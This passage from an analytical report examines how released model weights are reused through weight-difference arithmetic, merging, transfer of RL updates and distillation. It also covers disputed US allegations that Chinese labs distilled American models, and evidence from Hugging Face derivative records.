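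On the GSM8K test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 45.1 to 47.7 per cent and the 7-billion-parameter model from 55.3 to 58.9. The paper's headline gains of about 5 points also include the effect of adding "think step by step" to the prompt, which was not done for the unmodified model. All results come from single runs, and some of the gains are small enough to be chance. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the smaller model's gain of 2.2 points there means it solved about four more tasks. On BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the smaller model rose from 6.7 to 16.9 per cent, while the larger one gained only 0.9 points. But 6.7 per cent is close to random guessing, so part of the smaller model's gain may come from giving its answers in the expected form more often.

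It is also unclear how much of this difference is RL. If both donors started from the same weights θ₀, RL changed them by g and fine-tuning changed them by s, then

(θ₀ + g) − (θ₀ + s) = g − s

Adding the result to a recipient adds the RL change and also removes a fine-tuning change that the recipient may never have had.

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, avoid this problem by doing the stages in sequence. They fine-tune a model on some documents, use RL to teach it to answer questions about them from memory, and subtract the pre-RL weights from the post-RL weights. They then fine-tune another copy of the original model on different documents and add the difference. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 56.9 per cent this way, against 47.0 for the best earlier method. On ToolBench, which tests the use of software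 tools, success rates rose by 10.3 points on average, with gains extending to categories of tools the RL had not covered. A company that regularly updates a model with new documents could therefore run RL once and reuse the result after each update.

### Keeping one direction

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, attempted a harder transfer, from models that handle only text to models that also handle images. A common way to do this is to blend the language layers of the two models, for example 95 per cent recipient and 5 per cent donor. The blend moves the recipient towards the donor in every respect, because

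after − recipient = (before − recipient) + (after − before)

Only the last bracket comes from RL. The other one contains every way in which the donor and recipient already differed.

Ji and colleagues separated the two parts and then simplified the RL part. For each weight matrix, the change that RL made is itself a matrix, D. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

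D = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA add-on. Ji and colleagues kept only the largest piece, a₁b₁ᵀ, which they call the dominant direction of the change, and scaled it up to the size of the whole of D.

For this experiment, three text-only donor models were trained with RL on mathematics problems. Each was then blended into a related image model at 5 per cent strength, once using the full RL change and once using only its dominant direction. The table shows gains in percentage points over the unmodified image model. The first four tests combine images with mathematics, while MMStar is more general.

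| Recipient | RL change used | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | DynaMath | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | full | +1.7 | +3.3 | +3.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | one direction | +6.0 | +10.0 | +11.5 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3, 8B) | full | +1.7 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3, 8B) | one direction | +4.8 | +5.7 | +4.3 | +3.8 | +0.3 |
| Idefics2-8B (Mistral) | full | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
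| Idefics2-8B (Mistral) | one direction | +2.2 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +2.4 | −0.1 |

The single direction did better than the full change in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and in the other three it was behind by a third of a point or less. The gains were large for Qwen, moderate for LLaVA-NeXT and small for Idefics2, so a developer couldn't predict how large the improvement would be.

Control experiments on the Qwen model suggest that the choice of direction matters. The unmodified model scored 75.0 per cent on MathVista. Adding random directions of the same size lowered the score to about 74, and adding the smallest piece of the RL change lowered it to 73.1. Adding the dominant direction raised it to 81.0, but keeping sixteen directions instead of one raised it only to 78.3. The strength of the blend also matters. Blending in the full RL change at 100 per cent strength replaces the recipient's language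 layers with the donor's, and this lowered the score to 61.0.

Separating out the RL change helped mainly in finding the dominant direction. Adding that direction without the older differences between donor and recipient gave a score of 79.2. Also adding 5 per cent of those differences gave the best score, although adding them by themselves slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

### Merging several specialists

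Developers can use the same arithmetic to combine several models that started from one checkpoint:

θ_merged = θ_start + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …

The differences can conflict. If training raised a weight in one specialist and lowered it in another, adding the changes may cancel both. A method called TIES-merging discards the smallest changes. For each weight, it then checks whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. If a weight changed by +3, +1 and −2 thousandths in three specialists, a plain average would be +0.67 thousandths, while TIES-merging would give +2.

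*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares merging specialist models with training one model on every field. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, then gave each of five copies 400 steps of RL in a different field: mathematics, coding, science, following instructions or using tools. They gave another copy 1,000 steps on all five fields together. They also distilled the five specialists into one model, training it to match whichever specialist suited each task.

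| Model | Average score on nine tests | GPU-hours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 48.0 | 0 |
| Specialists, plain average | 53.7 | 15,779 |
| Specialists, TIES-merging | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| One model trained on all five fields | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Specialists, distilled into one model | 61.6 | 17,230 |

TIES-merging kept most of what the specialists had learned. The merged model scored higher than the mathematics specialist on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition (81.2 against 77.7 per cent), but lower than the coding specialist on LiveCodeBench (60.8 against 65.0).

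For a developer that has to do all the RL itself, merging saves no compute over joint training, which took 64 per cent as long to reach about the same result. With similar amounts of training (200 steps for each of five specialists against 1,000 joint steps), the joint model was ahead by about 4 points. Merging saves compute for someone who can download specialists that others have already trained, without having to run any of those 15,779 hours of training.

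### Why changes from RL may be easier to move

RL-trained models seem to merge better than fine-tuned ones. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enough is as Good as a Feast*. They trained specialists for five tasks from Llama 3.1 8B, some with fine-tuning and some with RL, and merged them in pairs. With TIES-merging, the fine-tuned models lost 19 per cent of their performance on average, while the RL-trained models lost 7 per cent. Logic puzzles were an exception, with a loss of 24 per cent even after RL.

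RL moved 21 to 25 per cent of the weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 74 to 80 per cent for fine-tuning. In mathematics, the overall change from RL was about an eighth as large as that from fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data. In RL, a model trains on its own attempts, which it was already likely to produce, so it needs only small corrections. These corrections also shrink as the model improves. Under the formula for Kimi K2, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt succeeds, whereas fine-tuning keeps pushing the model towards the given text.

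Some of the contrast may come from the training settings. Developers often use much smaller steps in RL, which produce smaller changes. Cheng and colleagues, for example, set the learning rate, which controls the step size, fifty times lower for RL than for fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why RL might transfer well. They compared the changes that fine-tuning and RL made to the same model and found them almost orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions, so adding one should hardly disturb the other. Two separate rounds of fine-tuning made clearly correlated changes. But Cao and colleagues also found near-zero correlation between the changes from Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 and those in a version distilled from DeepSeek R1, which was trained to imitate R1. They attribute low correlation to training data with little overlap. With billions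 of weights, any two unrelated changes are likely to be nearly orthogonal, so orthogonality can't by itself explain why RL would transfer well.

Ji and colleagues' results suggest another reason, that the useful part of an RL change is simple. When they put just the dominant direction of the change back into the Qwen donor, its MATH score rose from 62.0 to 75.8 per cent, nearly the 76.2 it had reached with the full change. In a typical matrix, that direction made up only 18 per cent of the change, measured by the sum of squares, compared with 13 per cent for the Llama donor and 9 per cent for the Mistral donor. The recipients' gains were also largest for Qwen and smallest for Mistral, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

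The RL-trained donor did not always do better than the fine-tuned one, though. When Ji and colleagues transferred the full change, the fine-tuned donor gave a slightly higher score on MathVista (77.1 against 76.7). When they transferred only the dominant direction, the RL-trained donor gave the higher score (81.0 against 78.0).

### Which models are compatible?

Zbeeb and colleagues list three requirements. The donor and recipient need the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart, and the same tokenizer. They should also come from the same family of pretrained checkpoints. This method can't add the weight difference between two Llama models to a Qwen model, because the matrices have different shapes.

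A fine-tuning difference may not transfer even between two checkpoints from the same training run. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters. Three came from the main stage and two from the shorter mid-training stage that followed. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting differences to the other checkpoints. The final checkpoint scored 65.5 per cent on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the difference from the other mid-training checkpoint raised its score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 it reached through direct fine-tuning. Adding the difference from the earliest checkpoint lowered its score to 19.6.

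Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that any blend of their weights also works well. The recipient must also be capable enough, since the early checkpoints gained much less from borrowed differences than from their own fine-tuning. A poor match can still be a good starting point for further training. After the final checkpoint had collapsed to 19.6, ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 78.6, again higher than direct fine-tuning.

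A new version of a model can break compatibility without changing the architecture. *Heirloom* (2026) tests add-ons that personalise a phone's language model for its user. When the underlying Qwen3-4B model got new weights and a new way of encoding word positions, copying over the old add-ons lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and left 18 of the 19 users worse off. New add-ons trained to reproduce the old model's behaviour came within a point of its accuracy. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) similarly recommends weight merging for closely related versions, and distillation where the old and new weights don't correspond. The Direct-OPD method also transfers the change made by RL without adding any weights.

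The arithmetic also requires public checkpoints from before and after the RL. Moonshot released both for Kimi K2, but the difference between them reflects fine-tuning as well as RL. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B without a base model, so the earlier checkpoint is missing. Using a substitute for a missing checkpoint loses some of the benefit. When Ji and colleagues subtracted an earlier checkpoint instead of the RL's actual starting point, the Qwen model scored 77.8 on MathVista, compared with 81.0 using the actual starting point and 75.0 for the original model.

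### Does reinforcement learning become free?

Adding the difference to another model takes almost no additional compute. Ji and colleagues needed 90 seconds to extract the dominant directions and write the new model to disk, plus 3 GPU-hours to find the best strength. A law that counted only added compute would therefore count almost none in this case.

Somebody still has to train the donor, however. Zbeeb and colleagues say that their method reuses past computation and that the donor's cost is "externalized". Ji and colleagues trained all their donors themselves and call this "a separate upstream cost". If a donor's RL costs C and n developers reuse it, the average cost falls to about C/n per developer, so the saving is large only if the donor has many compatible recipients. Popular families such as Llama and Qwen have many, but a model with an unusual architecture may have none outside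 the company that made it.

The saving also depends on how well the transferred training works. On MATH, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with transferred post-training scored 16 points lower than Meta's own version, which had received newer and more extensive post-training. A developer who wants the best result would still have to do some training, but could start from the merged model and perhaps finish sooner.

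The donor's RL may also have harmed some abilities, and adding the difference to another model can transfer the harm as well as the gains. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. The recipient's developer would therefore have to test the new model as thoroughly as if it had run the RL itself.

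The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Larger models may merge more easily. In Ren and colleagues' tests of instruction following, fine-tuned models lost 36 per cent of their performance when merged at 3 billion parameters and 18 per cent at 24 billion, while RL-trained models lost 5 per cent at the smaller size and nothing at the larger. But all of these models use every weight for every token, whereas Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses only some of them for each token. Their RL runs were also far smaller than Cursor's. Reusing Composer 2.5's training by arithmetic would require Cursor to publish the model's weights, and the result could be added only to close relatives of Kimi K2.5.

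## How can a released model teach another model?

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. The two can differ in size and design, whereas weight arithmetic works only between closely related models, because every change has to match a weight in the recipient. A developer can even distil a closed model by paying to use it, but open weights give the student more information to learn from and can't be withdrawn.

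### Three forms of distillation

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers. A developer sends the teacher a set of problems, discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. The weakness, which *MOPD* (2026) describes, is that the student is trained only on text the teacher wrote. When it later generates its own text, it can drift into situations that never came up in training.

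The second form uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose that at some point the teacher gives "so" a probability of 55 per cent and "therefore" 40 per cent. A written answer contains only the word the teacher happened to pick, and the student would need many answers to learn that the other is nearly as good. The probabilities contain this information at once. At each position, training minimises

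Σ p_teacher(v) · log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

In on-policy distillation, the third form, the student writes the answer. The teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities at each position, and training minimises the same kind of sum with the roles swapped:

Σ p_student(v) · log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

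*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that on-policy distillation corrects the student at the points it reaches in its own attempts. The student also gets much more feedback than in RL, because every token gets a score, while a 10,000-token attempt in RL may get only one.

A service that returns only text supports the first form and can also grade a student's finished work, as Kimi K2.6 did for Harvey, but it can't supply a probability for each token. With the weights, a developer can use all three forms, as long as the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. If they don't, the probabilities refer to different tokens and have to be translated somehow. The developer can also see all of the teacher's reasoning and compare the teacher with its checkpoint from before RL, if that is public.

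The owner of a closed model can also interfere with distillation. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Developers can't do this to a released model running on someone else's computers.

### R1 and its students

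DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 made the first form famous. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without any RL. For comparison, it also ran more than 10,000 steps of RL directly on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Qwen 32B with its own RL | Qwen 32B distilled from R1 |
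|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on every test and was probably far cheaper. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the training went through them twice, distillation took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That would cost a few thousand dollars at the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1, which a downstream developer doesn't pay.

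RL has since raised the score of a model this size well above 47. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025, scored 79.5 on AIME 2024 after some initial fine-tuning and large-scale RL. But distillation still takes less compute. The Qwen3 technical report (2025) compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained on written answers. RL raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model raised it from the same starting point to 74.4 and took about 1,800 GPU-hours.

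Distillation and RL also work well together. R1-Distill-1.5B, one of R1's smallest students, scored 28.5 on AIME 2024. Another group trained it further with RL, and the resulting model, JustRL-1.5B, scored 51.3.

### Shrinking a released model

Developers also use distillation to repair a model after cutting parts out of it. They run the model on sample text, measure how much each unit or layer contributes to the output, and delete the least useful ones. Then they retrain the smaller model to match the original's probabilities.

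In 2024 Nvidia's researchers cut Llama 3.1 from 8 billion parameters to about 4 billion this way. They retrained the small model on 94 billion tokens, whereas Meta had pretrained the original on about 15 trillion. The smaller model scored around five points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Nvidia didn't have Meta's training data, so it first had to fine-tune the teacher on its own data to make the teacher's outputs more useful for training. This took extra compute, but the total was still a small fraction of what pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on trillions of tokens would take. The smaller model is also cheaper to run, which helps developers who can download a large model but can't afford the hardware for it.

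### Passing on only what reinforcement learning changed

All of these methods imitate the teacher, which is a problem if the teacher is worse than the student. Developers might still want a weak teacher, because RL takes much less compute on a small model, which generates its attempts faster. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Direct-OPD, which gives the student only the change RL made to the small model.

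1. Run RL on a small model, and keep the checkpoints from before and after.
2. Have the stronger student write answers to a set of problems, stopping at about 2,000 tokens.
3. At each position, take the tokens that the student considers most likely, and look up their probabilities in both small checkpoints.
4. Give each token v the reward log p_after(v) − log p_before(v). This is positive if RL made the small model more likely to choose that token, and negative if it made it less likely.
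5. Train the student towards tokens with high rewards, with a penalty of strength α for moving away from its original behaviour.

The subtraction is like the one that gives a weight difference, but it uses the logarithms of probabilities instead of weights, so the two models don't need matching layers.

The reason this works comes from a standard result about RL. Suppose RL maximises a score R, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The best possible result gives each answer y the probability

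p_after(y) = p_before(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

log p_after(y) − log p_before(y) = R(y)/β − log Z

Since Z is the same for every answer to a given problem, the difference between the two checkpoints ranks answers in the same order as the original score. A developer who has both checkpoints can recover the reward without the tests or answer keys that produced it. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), which builds on the method, points out that this holds for an idealised teacher that has reached the optimum. Real RL runs stop earlier, so the recovered reward is approximate.

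With this reward, the best possible student has

p_new(y) ∝ p_student(y) · (p_after(y) / p_before(y))^(1/α)

Suppose a problem has one right answer and one wrong one. The student gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The small model did so 20 per cent of the time before RL and 40 per cent after. Imitating the small model would lower the student's rate to 40 per cent. Direct-OPD with α = 1 doubles the student's weight on the right answer (0.6 × 2 = 1.2) and multiplies its weight on the wrong one by three quarters (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3). The student then gives the right answer 1.2/1.5, or 80 per cent, of the time.

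Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used R1-Distill-1.5B as the "before" checkpoint and JustRL-1.5B as the "after" one.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | after | AIME 2025, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (RL) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Direct-OPD) | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B (Direct-OPD) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
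| Qwen3-4B (Direct-OPD) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Two of the students still improved, even though they were already better than the small model after its RL. When R1-Distill-7B instead learned from JustRL-1.5B by ordinary on-policy distillation, its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7 to about 50, just below its teacher's.

Each transfer took about 4 hours on 8 A100 chips, or 32 GPU-hours. The saving depends on who trained the small model. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues did all the training themselves. RL took about 160 hours on 32 chips for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training the small model and transferring the result therefore took about half as much compute as training the large one directly, and it scored better for the same number of RL steps. A developer who can download both small checkpoints needs only the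 32 GPU-hours for the transfer, which is about 0.3 per cent of the compute for training the large model directly if that training also used 32 chips.

The method is fragile partly because the reward is a ratio, so it can be large for tokens that hardly matter. If RL raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the reward is 2.3 (log 10), while doubling the probability of a common token gives only 0.7. A student that favours such rare tokens can get high rewards without solving more problems. The penalty α guards against this, but its best value differs between pairs of models, so Feng and colleagues adjust it automatically during training. Longer practice answers also made the results worse. With answers of up to 6,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.6 on the AIME problems, compared with 48.8 at 2,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small models'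 judgements become unreliable late in a long answer.

The evidence is also narrow. The tests were all in mathematics, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems. The Qwen3 models and R1's small students both descend from Alibaba's Qwen models and use almost the same tokens, though Feng and colleagues describe the students as coming from two families. A second pair of small checkpoints with different training data did produce similar gains, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky RL run. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* extends the idea to other contrasting pairs, which can be a larger and a smaller base model or one model that sees a correct hint and then a wrong one.

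### Several teachers for one student

A developer may want to combine abilities from several released specialist models. *To Mix or To Merge* found that merging the specialists' weights, training one model on all the fields jointly, and distilling the specialists into one model gave similar average scores. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, ran a similar comparison on two Qwen3 models, with more attention to individual skills. They used RL to train five specialists, in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. In the distillation runs, the student model wrote its own answers, and the specialist for that type of problem scored each token.

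The table shows each model's average over eight tests, the 4B model's score on IFBench (instruction following), and the 8B model's score on AIME 2026 (mathematics). The specialists' scores come from five separate models, each tested in its own field. The GPU-hours are for the 4B model.

| Method | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | IFBench, 4B | AIME 2026, 8B | GPU-hours if specialists exist | GPU-hours in total |
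|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.0 | 42.0 | 30.3 | 14.6 | – | – |
| Five specialists | 63.9 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 39.9 | – | 5,220 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 53.7 | 41.0 | 43.3 | about 0 | 5,220 |
| Joint RL | 62.3 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 3,042 | 3,042 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 741 | 5,960 |

Results differed greatly between fields, which the averages don't show. Training in any one of mathematics, science and coding helped with the other two, so a merged or jointly trained model could beat the mathematics specialist. Training in the other fields didn't improve instruction following, and merging and joint training both lost much of the instruction-following specialist's improvement. Distillation kept nearly all of it, because each type of problem had its own teacher. But the distilled models didn't surpass their teachers on average. They learned to match the teachers'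 behaviour and weren't rewarded for solving problems that the teachers couldn't.

For a developer starting from nothing, distillation takes more compute than joint RL or merging. If the specialists are free to download, distillation takes about a quarter as much compute as joint RL, and merging takes almost none. Open release can therefore reverse how the methods rank by compute.

None of the methods seems to have taught the 4B model to solve new problems. Wu and colleagues gave each version 32 attempts at every AIME problem, and the combined models' best-of-32 scores were no better than the starting model's. This is unsurprising for distillation, since all the teachers came from the same starting model as the student. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a teacher with a different starting model can teach a student new ways of solving problems, which is a reason to expect more from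 distilling a stronger released model than from combining versions of the same model.

### From a closed model to public weights

When a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights secret, a customer can still train an open-weight model on the closed model's answers and publish the result. Anyone can then download a model with some of the closed model's abilities without opening an account with the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, but those terms bind their customers, and someone who downloads the published weights may never have been a customer.

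AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives examples of the first step. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it.

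Capabilities can pass through several models in this way. The three US agencies claim that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If so, Cursor's Composer 2, which started from K2.5, inherited a little of OpenAI's training through a Chinese company. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee warn that such origins are hard to trace, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

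A student model can learn from a teacher only what appears in its answers. A student trained on 10,000 solutions may pick up a style of reasoning, but it doesn't acquire all of the teacher's knowledge. It must still start from a capable base model, which somebody has to pretrain.

### How much does distillation explain?

American officials say that distillation explains most of China's progress in AI. In an advisory published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid who was asking. The agencies describe distillation as "the critical core" of the companies' development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

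A few billion tokens could not have replaced pretraining, because a billion is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the text that Moonshot used to pretrain K2. But they could matter a great deal in post-training. At 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples used to teach R1's student models to reason come to only four billion tokens. The data would also have been cheap. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) quotes an American executive who mentions prices of $30 to $50 per million output tokens for US models. At those prices, four billion tokens cost $120,000 to $200,000. If the allegation is true, the main cost missing from DeepSeek's figure is the far larger sum that American companies spent on training the teacher models.

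Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before any of them, and V3 came out even earlier. The three models could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself released for anyone to download.

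The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, a week after K3's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs. The September advisory repeats the accusation. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

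Fifteen days is long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on another model's answers, though certainly too short to pretrain K3, so Xian's reply doesn't rule out a late addition of Fable data. The window may also have been longer. Chan and O'Brien write that US export controls kept Fable offline for more than two weeks around June, which suggests some people had access before then.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, had already denied on 21 July that K3 was a distilled copy, and credited its performance to new designs for the network and the training algorithm. *正听* (2026), a commentary in China's official science newspaper, 科技日报, argues that copying couldn't produce a model near the top of several international rankings. The new architecture is evidence of original work, since nobody can learn an unpublished network design from a chatbot's answers. But a company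 can invent an architecture and also fine-tune on a rival's outputs, so the architecture doesn't settle whether Moonshot used Fable.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and several of the experts in Shen's article point out that the output of an AI model has no copyright.

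The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate accusations against seven Chinese labs measures its overall role. The House report also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on American models, but it draws on the same advisory, so it isn't independent confirmation. Training a model with and without the American answers would test this directly, but only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models.

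The evidence fits describing distillation as "one factor among several" better than as "the critical core". Distillation can plausibly save a company much of the cost of post-training, and it helps most when the student model is well behind its teacher, but it can't replace pretraining for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

In July China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The claim would be hard to check, because an American company that distils an open-weight model on its own computers needs no account and leaves no record with the Chinese developer.

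## Who builds on released checkpoints, and what must they still supply themselves?

Many people who fine-tune, compress or merge a released model publish the result, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A model's page there can name the model it was built from, and researchers have used these entries to assemble family trees. The trees show what hobbyists, academics and some companies build, but they leave out models that companies don't publish. The best recent evidence on those unpublished models comes from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

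### Family trees on Hugging Face

For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), Wei, Kang and colleagues collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the site on 3 February 2026. About 750,000, or 29 per cent, had a usable link to another model. After removing faulty links, the researchers sorted the derivative models into four types.

| Type | Number | Share | Further training |
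|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (a small add-on, such as LoRA) | 270,177 | 41% | Add-on only |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 | 37% | Yes |
| Quantised (weights rounded to fewer bits) | 124,908 | 19% | Usually none |
| Merged | 14,455 | 2% | None |

Nearly four in five derivatives therefore involved some added training. Merging takes little compute, but few people publish merged models, perhaps because compatible models are hard to find.

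A few released models account for much of the reuse. The number of direct derivatives per model roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.92, so models with at least 100 derivatives are about an eighth as common as models with at least 10. The largest connected group contains 44 per cent of the models in the network, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, both several years old, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. In 2025 the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. These counts cover every kind of model on the site, so a large share of the derivatives are things like image styles and small text classifiers, which are weak evidence about the spread of advanced capabilities.

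In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found some chains of derivatives nearly 40 generations deep in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. Most chains are far shorter. Of the 191,072 fine-tuning links they recorded, about 21 per cent started from a model that was itself a fine-tune, and 6 per cent led to a model with at least three generations above it. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 is a typical small case, with 146 derivatives over five generations. Only two of the original model's 18 direct derivatives had derivatives of their own.

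Wei and colleagues also measured whether developers move on to a derivative or go back to its parent. They took 29,286 models that had both a parent and derivatives, and counted the new models that appeared in the 90 days after each one's release. If X new models built only on the derivative, Z only on its parent and Y on both, the score is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

The score runs from −1, when everyone keeps building on the parent model, to +1, when everyone switches to the derivative. The average was −0.53. A popular parent makes a low score almost inevitable, since a derivative that attracts 5 new models while its parent attracts 500 scores −0.98 however good it is. But the result fits the short chains that Laufer and colleagues found. Most developers start from a model that a large organisation trained, so they depend on a few organisations continuing to release new ones.

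Downloads give a rough idea of which models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads, counting each user at most once a day for each model. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models received 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers' 15.8 per cent. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22 per cent. The House committees give a much higher Chinese share, 41 per cent for the year before their November 2026 report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The two analyses cover different periods, and may also differ in whether they treat a Qwen model compressed by an American volunteer as Chinese.

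Most of this activity involves small models. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but a few very large models raise that average. The median was 406 million, about 1/2,500 the size of Kimi K2.

### What the records miss

Naming a parent on Hugging Face is optional, and nobody checks the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of the site's models document no parent. Developers trained some of these from scratch, but an unknown number are unrecorded derivatives. Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives have automatically generated descriptions. The licence also changes in 15 per cent of cases, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes in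 apparent breach of the parent's terms.

A model's weights often reveal which base model it came from, since further training changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model and compares this sample with samples from 37 known base models. In a test on real models, it identified the correct base model for all 13 derivatives. The tool needs access to the weights, so it could not have identified the base of Cursor's Composer 2, whose weights are not public. A determined developer may also be able to disguise a model's weights. The tool can't detect distillation, because a student model's weights are not derived from the teacher's.

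### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee spent seven months examining three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and questioned the companies in briefings, so their account includes details that download counts can't provide.

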